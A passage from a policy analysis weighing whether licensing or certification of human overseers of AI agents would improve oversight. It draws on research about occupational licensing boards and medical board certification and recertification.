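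Like Redbird, Carollo found more workers after licensing. Carollo's research, which Johnson describes in *Occupational Licensing in the United States*, used the dates when states first licensed each occupation. Wages were 4% higher 25 years later, and employment had risen modestly. Johnson concludes that the evidence on wages is consistent but the evidence on employment is much less so. In economic theory, licensing can raise employment as well as wages. If customers believe that licensed work is better, they pay more for it, and the higher wage can attract more people than the training deters.

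The studies also measure different things. Redbird and Carollo followed occupations after a law passed, whereas Kleiner and Soltas compared states during a single four-year period. A new law usually lets existing workers stay, so employment may not fall for years even if fewer people enter.

Licensing could raise or lower the number of people who become overseers. The job has no established entry route today, so a recognized credential might attract people who would not otherwise consider it. A voluntary certificate could do the same without barring anyone from the job.

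### Who writes the rules

In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) traced licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020 and found evidence of both public and private motives. States were more likely to license an occupation, and tended to do so earlier, if the work was complex or a mistake could seriously harm a customer. But they were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration increased competition for its existing members.

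Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Lawmakers might have passed some of these laws anyway in response to a public danger, but the timing suggests that organized lobbying helped.

States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration policies with stricter licensing requirements, which they seldom repealed. Someone who proposes a simple register of overseers should therefore expect pressure to turn it into a license.

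In recent decades, state politics has become a better predictor of when a licensing law passes, while the size of the occupation has become a worse one. Carollo and colleagues suggest that licensing may increasingly start with politicians instead of the profession. An overseer license would probably start that way too, because overseers are not yet an organized profession. But the legislature would probably leave the details to a board, whose members could raise the requirements long after the legislative debate ended.

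### Strict at entry, lenient afterwards

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor, attended dozens of licensing board meetings in Tennessee for her 2025 book, *The Licensing Racket*. Most members were part-time volunteers who worked in the occupation they regulated. In a 2026 Hoover Institution interview, *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It*, she said board members talked more about their profession's status than about money, though higher entry requirements served both.

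A licensing board for drug and alcohol counselors required about 1,500 hours of supervised work in the 1990s, then raised the requirement to 3,000 hours and later to 6,000. Another board stopped veterinary technicians from offering a pet-sitting service that included giving medicine, although owners were already giving the same treatments.

Boards were less strict about the conduct of people they had already admitted. Allensworth read a year of disciplinary decisions by several boards and found that some were ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about the harm the license was meant to prevent. Members of the alarm installers' board said the license protected elderly couples from salespeople who frightened them into buying a second system. When customers complained about such sales tactics, the board dismissed the complaints as business disputes.

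The tenfold difference partly reflects how easy each kind of case is to prove. A board can check a list for someone's license, but a complaint of fraud may be one person's word against another's. Allensworth also observed boards mainly in one state, so boards elsewhere may do better. Even so, a board that usually dismisses customers' complaints gives license holders little reason to be careful.

Medical boards could be lenient even in very serious cases. Allensworth saw them give doctors second, third and fourth chances. The cases discussed in the interview include doctors who traded sexual favors with patients or supplied them with drugs to resell. Defenders of this leniency argued that removing a doctor would waste $1.5 million of training and leave patients without care. But according to Allensworth, the boards were hostile to concerns about access to care when those concerns were a reason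 to admit more people to the profession.

Simple self-interest does not explain this leniency, since expelling a doctor would remove a competitor. Allensworth described an impulse to "circle the wagons", and the interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, suggested that board members identify with the practitioner in front of them. An overseer on a licensing board might likewise identify with a colleague who approved a fraudulent payment late in a shift, after 200 other requests. That sympathy might even be justified if the deployer had assigned too many requests. But the fear of losing a license can make overseers more careful only if the board sometimes revokes one.

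Allensworth still supports licensing for work that requires expert judgment and can seriously harm the public, but would have government officials make the decisions. In Tennessee, officials regulate cemetery operators, while a board dominated by funeral directors regulates funeral directors. Allensworth considers the cemetery rules simpler and more reasonable. In the UK, at least half of the people who regulate doctors are not doctors, and they are paid and trained for the work. An authority that licenses overseers could copy this arrangement, but it would have to find people who understand AI agents and do not work for the companies that sell or use them.

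### Who would gain from a strict rule

Nobody has studied a license for overseers of AI agents, so any claim about who would gain from one has to be inferred from other occupations. The table separates the evidence from the inference.

| Group | Evidence from other occupations | Inference about an overseer license |
|---|---|---|
| Training vendors | Redbird reports that vocational schools develop to serve new licenses | Vendors would gain from long mandatory courses, whether or not the courses helped overseers catch errors |
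| Large deployers | Plemmons and colleagues found more employees per firm and less self-employment in licensed industries | Large deployers could spread the cost of licensed staff over more work than small rivals could |
| Early certificate holders | Johnson notes that new laws usually exempt people already in the occupation | Holders of existing AI certificates would seek an exemption, then benefit from a shortage |

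The inference about large deployers is the least certain. Covering one agent around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people working 40 hours each. A small company might need all five for a few dozen requests a day, while a large one could have enough requests to keep them busy. But large deployers would also have to pay higher wages, and Stigler argued that businesses resist licensing for the people they hire. Large deployers would gain only if licensing hurt their smaller competitors more than it hurt them.

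Grandfathering, which exempts early certificate holders from the new exam, would also give the first licenses to people who had never taken it, just when the public was being told that licensed overseers were competent.

### How firms might avoid the license

If licensing reduced the number of overseers by 29% and agents made as many requests as before, each overseer would have about 40% more to review. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensed workers put in only 3% more hours, which would cover little of the increase. The remaining overseers might know more than the people they replaced but have less time to review each request.

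Deployers could respond to licensing by giving agents more autonomy. This is an inference, but a strong one, because the change is so easy to make in software. A homeowner who can't find an electrician has to wait or do the wiring, but a deployer that can't find an overseer can change a setting and let the agent carry on. Many users already turn off approval prompts to avoid the interruptions. Licensing would add a much larger burden to each approval, so companies would have more reason to do the same unless the law specified which actions a person must approve.

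If the law did require a license holder's approval, a company could have one license holder sign for many unlicensed reviewers and answer for their decisions. In a loosely comparable arrangement, many American states require a physician to oversee nurse practitioners. Johnson reports that well-child visits cost less in states that do not. Such rules have had no detectable effect on patients' health, so a required signature can apparently raise costs without improving the work. But nurse practitioners have extensive training, and a deployer's unlicensed reviewers might not.

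A deployer might also avoid licensing by changing job titles. Most engineers can work without a license because of the kind of work they do, and an overseer could become a "quality analyst" who merely advises on an agent's requests. Since the work takes place on a screen, the company could also move it to a state or country that doesn't require a license. Hartley and Kleiner found that countries with more licensing tend to have more informal employment. People may work informally to avoid the rules, but weak government could also cause both, and Hartley and Kleiner don't claim to know which explanation is right.

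### Whether slowing deployment would reduce harm

Supporters of a license could reply that a barrier to entry is useful even if it does not improve anyone's judgment. When an agent's mistakes harm outsiders, the company using it does not bear all the harm and may use it too much. Making overseers scarce would raise the cost of using agents and so reduce the number of mistakes. Kleiner and Soltas accept that harm to outsiders can justify a license, as when construction work endangers passersby.

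Whether the reply works depends on what companies do when overseers become scarce. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them wrong, and an overseer who reviews them all catches 60% of the errors. Eight errors get through. If the company responds to the license by cutting the agent to 700 actions, all of them reviewed, only 5.6 errors get through. But if it keeps all 1,000 actions and has only 600 reviewed, 12.8 get through: eight in the unreviewed actions and 4.8 that the overseer misses. The increase would be smaller if the unreviewed actions were the ones least likely to be wrong.

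When the company uses the agent less, somebody may still have to do the other 300 tasks. If people make more than eight uncaught errors per 1,000 tasks, moving the work back to them increases total uncaught errors. The licensing barrier would reduce harm most clearly where the work could wait or where people did it more safely than the agent.

The reply is therefore plausible for actions that legally require a person's approval, if companies cannot easily evade the requirement. For everything else, a license raises the cost of reviewed use of agents but not of unreviewed use. A government that wanted to slow a dangerous use of agents could restrict that use directly, without making it harder to hire people to check other uses.

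## Whether board-certified specialists do better work

A voluntary credential should keep fewer people out of a job than a license does. American medicine has relied on one, board certification, for decades. Doctors who score high on board exams seem to have fewer patient deaths than those who score low. It is much less clear that certified doctors do better than uncertified ones, and neither comparison shows what happens when an employer or a government makes the certificate compulsory.

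### Training, exams and private boards

Every American doctor needs a state license. Getting one requires medical school, accredited residency training (supervised work as a new doctor) and licensing exams, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Physician Licensure, Board Certification and the National Practitioner Data Bank*. Board certification is a separate, optional credential that shows expertise in a specialty such as anesthesiology or internal medicine.

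Private boards award the certificates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations*, describe the anesthesiology board's process. Candidates must pass a written exam, which mainly tests knowledge, and then an oral exam, where they explain how they would manage patients in set scenarios, including complications and unexpected changes. The anesthesiology board is one of 24 in the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), all of which give a written exam. Fourteen also gave an oral one at the time of the study.

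### How the certificate became nearly compulsory

Doctors need a hospital's permission, called privileges, to treat patients there. In a survey of members of NAMSS (2018), an association for people who check doctors' credentials, 71% of about 850 respondents said their facility required ABMS certification for privileges. Fierce Healthcare's *More hospitals want board-certified pediatricians* reports that the share of hospitals requiring certification for pediatricians' privileges rose from 67% in 2005 to 80% in 2010. Many health plans also require doctors to be certified or to commit to becoming certified within a set time, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *Verifying board certification during your provider enrollment process*.

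Federal rules allow hospitals to require certification but not to make it the only criterion. *Use of Board Certification to Credential Internists* (1995), from the internists' society ASIM, listed other evidence hospitals and insurers could consider, such as a large practice of satisfied patients or measured outcomes. That evidence takes work to collect and judge, whereas a certificate takes minutes to verify, which is probably one reason hospitals and insurers came to favor certification.

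*Factors Associated With American Board of Medical Specialties Member Board Certification* followed 42,440 people who graduated from American medical schools between 1997 and 2000, and 87.3% of them were certified by March 2009. ABPS (2025), a rival certifying body, accuses ABMS and its boards of using their dominance to extract money from doctors. ABPS would gain from weakening a competitor, but a dominant certifier does have that incentive. If large deployers required overseers of AI agents to hold a certificate, its issuer would have similar power over them.

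### Certified and uncertified doctors

In 2002, Sharp and colleagues published a systematic review of research on certification and patients' outcomes. They found only 13 suitable studies, with 33 relevant results. Sixteen favored certified doctors, 14 showed no difference and three favored uncertified doctors. A 2006 critique, *Does specialty board certification influence clinical outcomes?*, argued that these data showed no credible link and that the review's conclusions were "enthusiastic but unjustified."

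Chance alone would rarely produce a split of sixteen results to three. But if certified doctors tend to work in better hospitals, many studies could show better results for them even if certification itself made no difference.

Silber and colleagues faced this problem in a study of anesthesiologists, also from 2002. They used the records of nearly 145,000 elderly patients who had surgery in Pennsylvania between 1991 and 1994. Of these patients, 8,894 had a mid-career anesthesiologist who wasn't board certified. After adjustment for other risks, their odds of dying were 13% higher than the other patients', or 3.8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

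The uncertified anesthesiologists also tended to work in hospitals with disadvantages such as smaller size, fewer nurses per bed and a smaller share of certified surgeons. If a patient died because a ward had too few nurses, the death still counted against the anesthesiologist's group. Silber and colleagues considered certification an important factor but warned against using it in isolation.

Hospitals can matter more than individual doctors. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 patients in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals and attributed about 12% of the variation in the likelihood of death to the hospital and 5% to the doctor. In models that included certification alongside doctors' licensing exam scores, the estimated odds of death were about 13% lower with a certified doctor, but chance could explain the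 difference. Silber and colleagues found a gap of about the same size, so the result is better read as imprecise than as evidence that certification makes no difference.

Certified and uncertified doctors also differ before either group takes a board exam. Among the graduates who chose emergency medicine, 87.4% of those with top scores on an earlier licensing exam became certified, compared with 73.6% of those who had failed it on their first attempt. Certified doctors might therefore have done better even without the boards.

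Studies of heart attack patients disagree about whether those treated by board-certified doctors are less likely to die. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) summarizes one study of 101,251 Medicare patients in which certified doctors gave the recommended drugs more often, but their patients were just as likely to die. In another, covering about 40,000 admissions, patients of certified doctors had 15% lower mortality.

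Buscemi and colleagues conclude that existing studies do not show substantially better care from certified doctors. They contrast certification with the standard performance measures that the accrediting body for American hospitals introduced in July 2002. In the hospitals that started out worst, the share of heart attack patients given aspirin on admission rose from 78% to 93% in two years. No certification study in their review found an effect that large. Aspirin use might have risen anyway, but the comparison suggests that measuring an organization's work can achieve more than checking its staff's certificates.

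### Doctors with high and low scores

Comparing doctors by exam score avoids some of these problems, because the comparison can cover doctors who all completed the same kind of training. The most informative study of this kind is *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024). It covered 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay) who finished training between 2016 and 2018. It included 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 by their patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people.

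Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, so a shortage of nurses would affect high and low scorers alike. They also adjusted for patients' characteristics, doctors' years of experience and the year. They then repeated the analysis with the ratings supervisors had given each doctor at the end of residency.

| Outcome | Top quarter of exam scores, compared with bottom quarter | High supervisor ratings, compared with low |
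|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 8.0% lower (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%) | No clear difference |
| Readmission within 7 days | 9.3% lower (5.7% to 13.0%) | No clear difference |
| Death within 30 days | 3.5% lower (0.4% to 6.7%) | No clear difference |
| Readmission within 30 days | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Length of stay | No clear difference | No clear difference |
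| Consultations with other specialists | 2.4% more (0.8% to 3.9%) | No clear difference |

About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. By 30 days, 8.8% had died, so a 3.5% reduction is also about three fewer per 1,000. The high scorers' early advantage therefore seems to have lasted, although the 30-day estimate is compatible with almost no benefit.

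Scores on the licensing exams show a similar pattern. Abulela and colleagues found that a patient's odds of dying in the hospital were 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's score (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Their sample contained only doctors who had passed, so the link would probably be stronger among everyone who took the exams.

None of these researchers assigned patients to doctors at random. Doctors who score higher may also be more diligent or have trained at better hospitals, so the knowledge tested may not fully explain the link between scores and results.

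However well scores predict results, hospitals usually ask only for the certificate, which doesn't show the score. If 87% of doctors pass and everyone who fails is in the bottom quarter, about half of that quarter still gets certified, and the hospital cannot tell those doctors from the ones at the top. A pass-only certificate for overseers would similarly leave out much of what a deployer would want to know.

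### What supervisors miss and what they notice

The study found no link between supervisors' ratings and patients' outcomes, which is surprising because supervisors spend years watching new doctors treat patients, while the exam takes about a day. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which the exam also measures, predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a death rate 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so the ratings could have some value that the study was too imprecise to detect.

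One possible reason is leniency. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, point out that supervisors may treat the recommended rating for new graduates as a graduation requirement and so be reluctant to give anything lower. If nearly all graduates get the same rating, it can't predict much about how their later work will differ.

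Chen and colleagues used supervisors' ratings from six months before graduation instead of the final ones. They linked these ratings to 87,885 patient surveys about 1,349 primary care doctors in their first year of independent practice. Doctors whom supervisors had rated higher for communication received the top overall rating from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for those rated lower. So supervisors can notice how a doctor treats people. Results for surgical complications and deaths are mixed. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found no link with earlier ratings, but two others found one.

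Anesthesiology supervisors also noticed some serious problems in trainees. Zhou and colleagues followed 49,278 doctors who entered training between 1971 and 2011 and recorded when a state restricted or revoked a license or took other disciplinary action. Training reports were available for fewer than half of the doctors. Among these, doctors with at least one unsatisfactory report were disciplined at about three times the rate of the others, after adjustment for exam results.

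The same study complicates the case for written exams, because passing the written exam alone was barely associated with less discipline later. Doctors who passed only the written exam faced action at 3.5 times the rate of those who passed both the written and oral exams on the first attempt. For those who passed neither, it was 3.6 times.

Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that an oral exam measures skills that a written exam does not. That may be right, but the most common reason for the more serious actions was substance use, which neither exam tests. Addiction might also prevent a doctor from completing the exams.

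The contrast between scores and ratings is therefore a good argument for preferring a demanding exam to a manager's general impression, but not to evidence from the job. Kane and colleagues recommended judging teachers on their early results, measured by students' test scores rather than a principal's opinion. A manager who thinks highly of a quick and agreeable overseer may be as wrong as a lenient residency supervisor. A record of how many planted errors the overseer caught would be less likely to mislead.

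### Boards that study their own exams

Many of these researchers have a stake in the answer.

| Study | What it supports | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | The internal medicine board's exam | The lead author and at least one other author work for that board |
| Abulela and colleagues | The licensing exams | Researchers within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exams |
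| Zhou and colleagues | The anesthesiology board's oral exam | That board funded it, and five authors were its staff or directors |
| Chen and colleagues | Supervisors' ratings | Authors came from the body that collects the ratings, the company that ran the surveys, and Johns Hopkins |
| Silber and colleagues | Certification, with reservations | A University of Pennsylvania researcher led it, with some federal funding |
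| Buscemi and colleagues | No strong case for certification | Physicians at Texas Tech University |

Each of the first four studies favors a measure that its authors' own organization runs. That doesn't make the findings wrong. These organizations hold the data, so outsiders often cannot do the research without them. Gray and colleagues included a Harvard professor and published in a leading journal, and the anesthesiology board's researchers reported the weak result for their written exam. But an organization that sells an exam has little reason to look for evidence against it, or to publicize any it finds. An authority that licenses overseers could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers access, from the start, to exam scores and records of missed errors.

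The boards' publicity also goes further than the research. *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), the announcement of the Gray study by ABIM, the internal medicine board, quotes a co-author who said the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes," but the study found only an association. Johnson, an insurer's medical director, wrote in *Staying Sharp, Earning Trust, Ensuring Quality* (2025) for ABMS that studies suggest lower mortality among certified doctors' patients, though the stronger evidence concerns doctors' exam scores.

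Critics have asked for randomized trials, in which chance would decide which doctors get certified. McDonald, a senior vice president at the board and a co-author of the Gray study, gave the board's answer in *Associations Between Medical Knowledge and Patient Outcomes* (2024). McDonald argued that certification is an assessment that helps to predict how patients will fare, not a treatment, and that the best way to test a prediction is to follow large groups of doctors and patients.

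This is a good answer for a patient choosing a doctor, who only needs to know which one is likely to do better. It isn't enough for a hospital or government that wants to require certification. Even if the exam itself doesn't change doctors, requiring certification changes who works, how they prepare and how many people are available. The studies of scores don't test the effects of such a requirement.

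### From choosing overseers to requiring an exam

Suppose a company gives its 40 overseers an exam. The quarter with the lowest scores catches 55% of agents' errors, and the next three quarters, in order of rising scores, catch 60%, 65% and 70%. The exam predicts performance well, and the company would be sensible to use it when deciding whom to hire or who should oversee the riskiest agents.

Now a law bars the lowest quarter from the job. If the company replaces those ten people with others who do as well as the remaining 30, the average hit rate rises from 62.5% to 65%. If it cannot find replacements, each remaining overseer has a third more requests to review. If the extra load lowers their hit rate by more than 2.5 percentage points, the company will catch a smaller share of errors than before, even though every overseer is licensed and the exam predicts performance as well as it did.

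A requirement could also improve oversight more than this arithmetic suggests, because people who must pass an exam will study for it. McDonald reports that taking part in learning activities is not associated with better outcomes unless doctors also demonstrate what they know. If that holds for overseers, a test would be more useful than the attendance certificates that companies now file. Studying could instead raise scores without improving the work, making the exam a worse guide to who does it well. This doesn't seem to have happened with the medical exams, since Gray's hospitalists had strong reasons to cram and their scores still predicted deaths. But they had also spent years learning medicine beforehand, and nobody has yet shown that a shorter course of study for overseers would produce scores that predict performance as well.

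## Whether recertification keeps specialists competent

A certificate earned at 30 may reveal little about how well a doctor works at 55. American specialty boards therefore make doctors recertify, a requirement they call maintenance of certification or, more recently, continuing certification. When the internal medicine board introduced this requirement, avoidable hospital admissions did not fall detectably, although patients' care cost slightly less. Doctors who score well on recertification tests tend to have better results, but in the main recent study those results came before the test.

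### Doctors who never had to recertify

Until 1990, doctors who passed the internal medicine board's exam were certified for life. That year the board began issuing certificates that lasted ten years, so the first doctors had to recertify from 2000. Doctors who already had lifetime certificates were exempt, or "grandfathered", which created a natural experiment. Doctors certified in 1989 and 1991 had trained at about the same time, but only the later group had to recertify, because of a date rather than anything the doctors chose.

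Bradley Gray, a researcher at the board, and colleagues compared the two groups in *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations* (2014). They judged quality by hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented, and looked at how these changed between 1999–2000, before the later group's deadline, and 2002–2005, after it.

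| | Certified in 1991, had to recertify | Certified in 1989, exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 956 | 974 |
| Medicare patients | 84,215 | 69,830 |
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, before | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, after | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Cost per patient a year, before | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Cost per patient a year, after | $7,633 | $7,793 |

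Admissions and costs rose in both groups, probably in large part because the patients were getting older. After statistical adjustment, admissions grew by 0.1 more per 1,000 patients in the group that had to recertify (95% confidence interval 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more). Costs grew by $167 less per patient in that group (interval $64 to $271), or 2.5% of the average cost.

The requirement therefore probably prevented no more than about 3% of these admissions. But the study could not detect other benefits, such as fewer missed cancers, and it tested only the first version of the program. In an interview published as *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), the researchers said the results "neither rule out nor support" an effect on quality.

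The saving of $167 per patient is small, but each doctor who had to recertify had about 88 of these patients, so it comes to nearly $15,000 a year per doctor, far more than the board's fees. It is less certain that recertification caused the saving. A rival certifier, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), published a critique by its president, Teirstein, and two outside cardiologists, Cohen and Kirtane, in *Journal Club MOC Literature Review*. Teirstein objects that the exempt doctors were older and had lower scores on their first exam, and he suspects that the researchers searched through their data for a benefit. Cohen, who is neutral on recertification, considers the study one of the better ones but finds the saving unimpressive.

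The study compared changes over time, so Teirstein's first objection matters only if the exempt doctors' costs would have risen faster anyway, which is possible but not obvious.

In the same issue of JAMA, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues published *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (2014), which compared 71 internists who had to recertify with 34 who had lifetime certificates. The internists cared for 68,213 patients at four Veterans Affairs medical centers. After adjustment, the groups did not differ on any of ten measures of primary care, including cancer screening and blood pressure control.

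Hayes and colleagues studied so few doctors that they could have missed large differences. The odds that a patient took aspirin after a heart attack could have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher in one group than in the other. The result for colorectal screening was much more precise, and the odds could have differed by no more than about 11%.

Age is a harder problem, because the exempt doctors had certified about 30 years earlier and the others about 15. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for this, but the date of certification also determined who was exempt, so no adjustment can fully separate age from exemption. If experience and recertification both improve care, their effects could have canceled out. Kirtane notes that the hospitals already tracked their doctors' performance. A retest may add little where an employer does that.

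### Doctors who chose to keep their certificates

In *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, a 2018 study funded by the board, Gray and colleagues returned to the doctors certified in 1991. All 1,260 had faced the same requirement. By 2012, 786 had kept their certification and 474 had not.

Doctors who kept their certification gave their Medicare patients recommended tests more often. Of their patients due for a mammogram, 72.0% had one, compared with 67.8% of the other doctors' patients. Of their diabetic patients, 58.4% had blood sugar tests twice a year, compared with 54.4% of the other doctors' patients. After adjustment, the gaps on four of five measures ranged from 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The fifth measure, eye exams, showed no clear difference.

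In one study, a cutoff date determined which doctors had to recertify, and avoidable admissions were nearly the same whether or not they had to. In another, doctors chose whether to recertify, and the quality of care differed between those who did and those who didn't. Both results would make sense if retesting itself did little and careful doctors were more likely to keep their certificates. A doctor organized enough to recertify on time, for example, may also be organized enough to send patients for mammograms. But the studies measured different things, and retesting could plausibly lead to more routine tests without preventing admissions.

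Teirstein and colleagues review a 2015 study with similar results, on a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. Patients had higher odds of dying in the hospital if their doctor had never been certified, but not if the doctor had let a certificate lapse. Doctors with lapsed certificates performed only 5% of the procedures, but the upper end of the confidence interval for their patients' odds of death was only 6% above the comparison group's odds, so any harm from lapsing was probably small.

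### What retest scores predict

In 2022 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) began offering short sets of quarterly questions as an alternative to its ten-year exam. ABIM (2025) describes a JAMA Internal Medicine study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who answered these questions, covering over 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. They were also 5% less likely to return to the hospital within seven days.

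These patients were hospitalized in the two years before their doctors started on the questions, so answering the questions cannot have caused the difference. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* calls this timing the study's most glaring problem. Because of it, the study cannot support a claim that the questions improve care. The timing is a smaller problem for the claim that scores help to identify better doctors, although a hospital would rather know whether a score predicts how a doctor will perform in the future.

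Sensible Medicine also dismisses the gap in deaths as "pure noise", which goes too far because the earlier study of initial exam scores found a gap of about three deaths per 1,000. But the disputed estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.7 deaths per 1,000, and it covers only doctors who chose the questions over the exam.

Doctors in the two middle quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than those in the bottom quarter, almost the same advantage as the top quarter had. If this pattern is real, the test is useful for finding the weakest doctors but not for ranking the rest, which matters when deciding where to set a passing score.

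ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes a second study, from July 2026, of 7,089 internists and nearly 900,000 Medicare patients. Of the patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one of 25 services that rarely help, compared with 31% in the bottom quarter. The lead author, Jonathan Vandergrift, asked whether doctors who raise their scores over time will then order fewer of these services. This question matters most for a retesting requirement, and nobody has answered it yet.

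### From one exam a decade to thirty questions a quarter

The quarterly questions grew out of a dispute between internists and the internal medicine board. In 2014 the board required doctors to complete an assessment every two years in addition to the exam every ten, and internists "went into open revolt", according to *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017). Over the next seven years, all 24 ABMS boards adopted alternatives to their periodic exams. In January 2025 the family medicine board went further, replacing its ten-year cycle with a five-year one built around regular questions, according to LAFP's *ABFM's 5-Year Certification Cycle* (2025).

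In internal medicine, doctors get 30 questions each quarter, may look things up, and see an explanation and references after each answer. After five years, the board decides whether they have passed. Becker's Hospital Review's *The board assessment most physicians are choosing* puts the time needed at four hours, apparently per year, which would be two minutes a question. ABIM's *MOC Fees* lists $220 a year for the first certificate and $120 for each additional one. Doctors who prefer the ten-year exam pay another $700 for it.

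ABMS (2024) reviews research on recertification and gives the scientific argument for the new format. Doctors' knowledge fades after training, and people judge their own knowledge badly, so doctors who choose their own courses may never study what they have forgotten. Being tested helps people remember, and frequent short tests work better than cramming for one long exam. Studies in four specialties found that the new tests helped doctors learn.

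Frequent assessments can also inform specialists about new developments. When the Zika virus appeared, the obstetrics board used its regular assessment to send members information about the virus and check whether they had absorbed it. An exam given every ten years could have reached most of them only years later.

Doctors also like the new format better. In one survey of 4,016 pediatricians, 93% were satisfied with it. But their satisfaction doesn't show that the format helps patients, and ABMS acknowledges that nearly all the evidence on recertification predates it.

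### A test that almost everyone passes

ABIM reports that 98% to 99% of the certificates due for assessment each year meet the requirement. The detailed figures for 2025 show that few doctors lose a certificate by giving wrong answers.

| Route in 2025 | Certificates | Succeeded | Did not succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly questions | 84,406 | 83,295 (99%) | 1,111 (1%) |
| Yearly assessment for heart specialists | 5,474 | 5,184 (95%) | 290 (5%) |
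| Ten-year exam | 3,337 | 3,136 (94%) | 201 (6%) |
| Ten-year exam, in a final "grace year" | 1,455 | 515 (35%) | 940 (65%) |

Doctors who do not succeed by one of the first three routes keep their certificates for a grace year, during which they must pass the ten-year exam. The board counts them as having met the requirement during that year. Only the holders of the 940 certificates in the last row failed to meet it. In 820 of those cases the doctor never took the exam, and in the other 120, about one in 800 certificates overall, the doctor took it and failed.

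No doctor could yet have failed the quarterly questions by answering badly, because the program started in 2022 in most specialties and doctors are judged on their answers only after five years. All 1,111 doctors who did not succeed by that route in 2025 had failed to meet the participation rules. For now, the 99% figure mostly measures whether doctors took part, much as the recruiter's video certificate did.

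The figure also leaves out doctors who never returned for assessment. In the 2018 study, 38% of the doctors certified in 1991 had not kept their certification two decades later, although they were still treating Medicare patients. In family medicine, 5.6% of doctors certified between 1980 and 2000 never attempted to recertify, according to *Predictors of Attrition From Family Medicine Board Certification* (2018). More doctors seem to leave the system than fail its tests, and some may leave because they expect to fail.

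A test that so few people fail can improve oversight very little by removing people. Suppose 1,000 overseers catch an average of 60% of agents' errors, and a retest removes the ten worst, who catch 30%. Replacing them with average overseers raises the overall rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. The test could still help if people study for it or learn from the answers. A high pass rate could equally mean that everyone prepared or that the test is too easy to matter.

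Kirtane also points out that studies linking scores to patients' results compare high scorers with low scorers, not doctors just above the passing score with doctors just below it. If patients of the lowest-scoring quarter of doctors do die more often, a test that fails 1% leaves nearly all of those doctors in practice. Failing the whole quarter would be worse, because hospitals could not replace so many doctors. It would be better to use the scores to show low scorers what they got wrong and check whether they improve.

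### The dispute between doctors and boards

Doctors' main complaint is that recertification takes time and money without proven benefit. In a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 physicians that ABMS cites, only 14% said it was worth their time and effort. As an alternative, NBPAS recertifies doctors who complete continuing education, without an exam, and some hospitals and insurers accept its certificate, according to Hudes (2026), in *The American Board of Internal Medicine maintenance of certification lawsuit*.

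ABMS replies that a credential based only on attending courses is a "Certificate of Participation", because nobody has checked what the holder knows. It also cites a 2018 survey in which 95% of the public thought doctors should have to show that they are up to date. The first reply is good, but it is weakened by the fact that 90% of certificates recently met the internal medicine board's own requirement by a route on which nobody could yet fail for wrong answers.

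In *MOC patient outcomes* (2026), Hudes, a gastroenterologist, asks why the boards exempt tens of thousands of older doctors from repeated evaluation if it is essential for safety, and why younger doctors must comply if it isn't. The boards exempted the people whose training was most out of date, which is easy to explain as a way to win their consent but hard to defend as a safety measure.

Both sides accept that most of the evidence is observational. Sensible Medicine calls for a randomized trial comparing testing with ordinary continuing education. Teirstein thinks a proper trial would be impossible, because doctors would know which group they were in. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers could still count deaths and hospital admissions from records.

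Doctors have also sued, arguing that the boards illegally tie two products together by making anyone who wants to stay certified keep buying recertification. Courts have rejected this argument several times:

- In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the internal medicine board's victory over a group of internists, as Competition Policy International's *Medical Board Wins Appeal of Antitrust Suit* reports.
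- In 2022 another appeals court ruled against a radiologist who could not show a distinct market for recertification, according to Justia's *Siva v. American Board of Radiology* (2022).
- In October 2025 the same court ruled 2–1 for the psychiatry and neurology board. MLex's *American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology wins against US tying case* (2025) notes that the complaint did show a monopoly, but not illegal tying. The court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Law360's *Emily Lazarou, et al v. American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology*.

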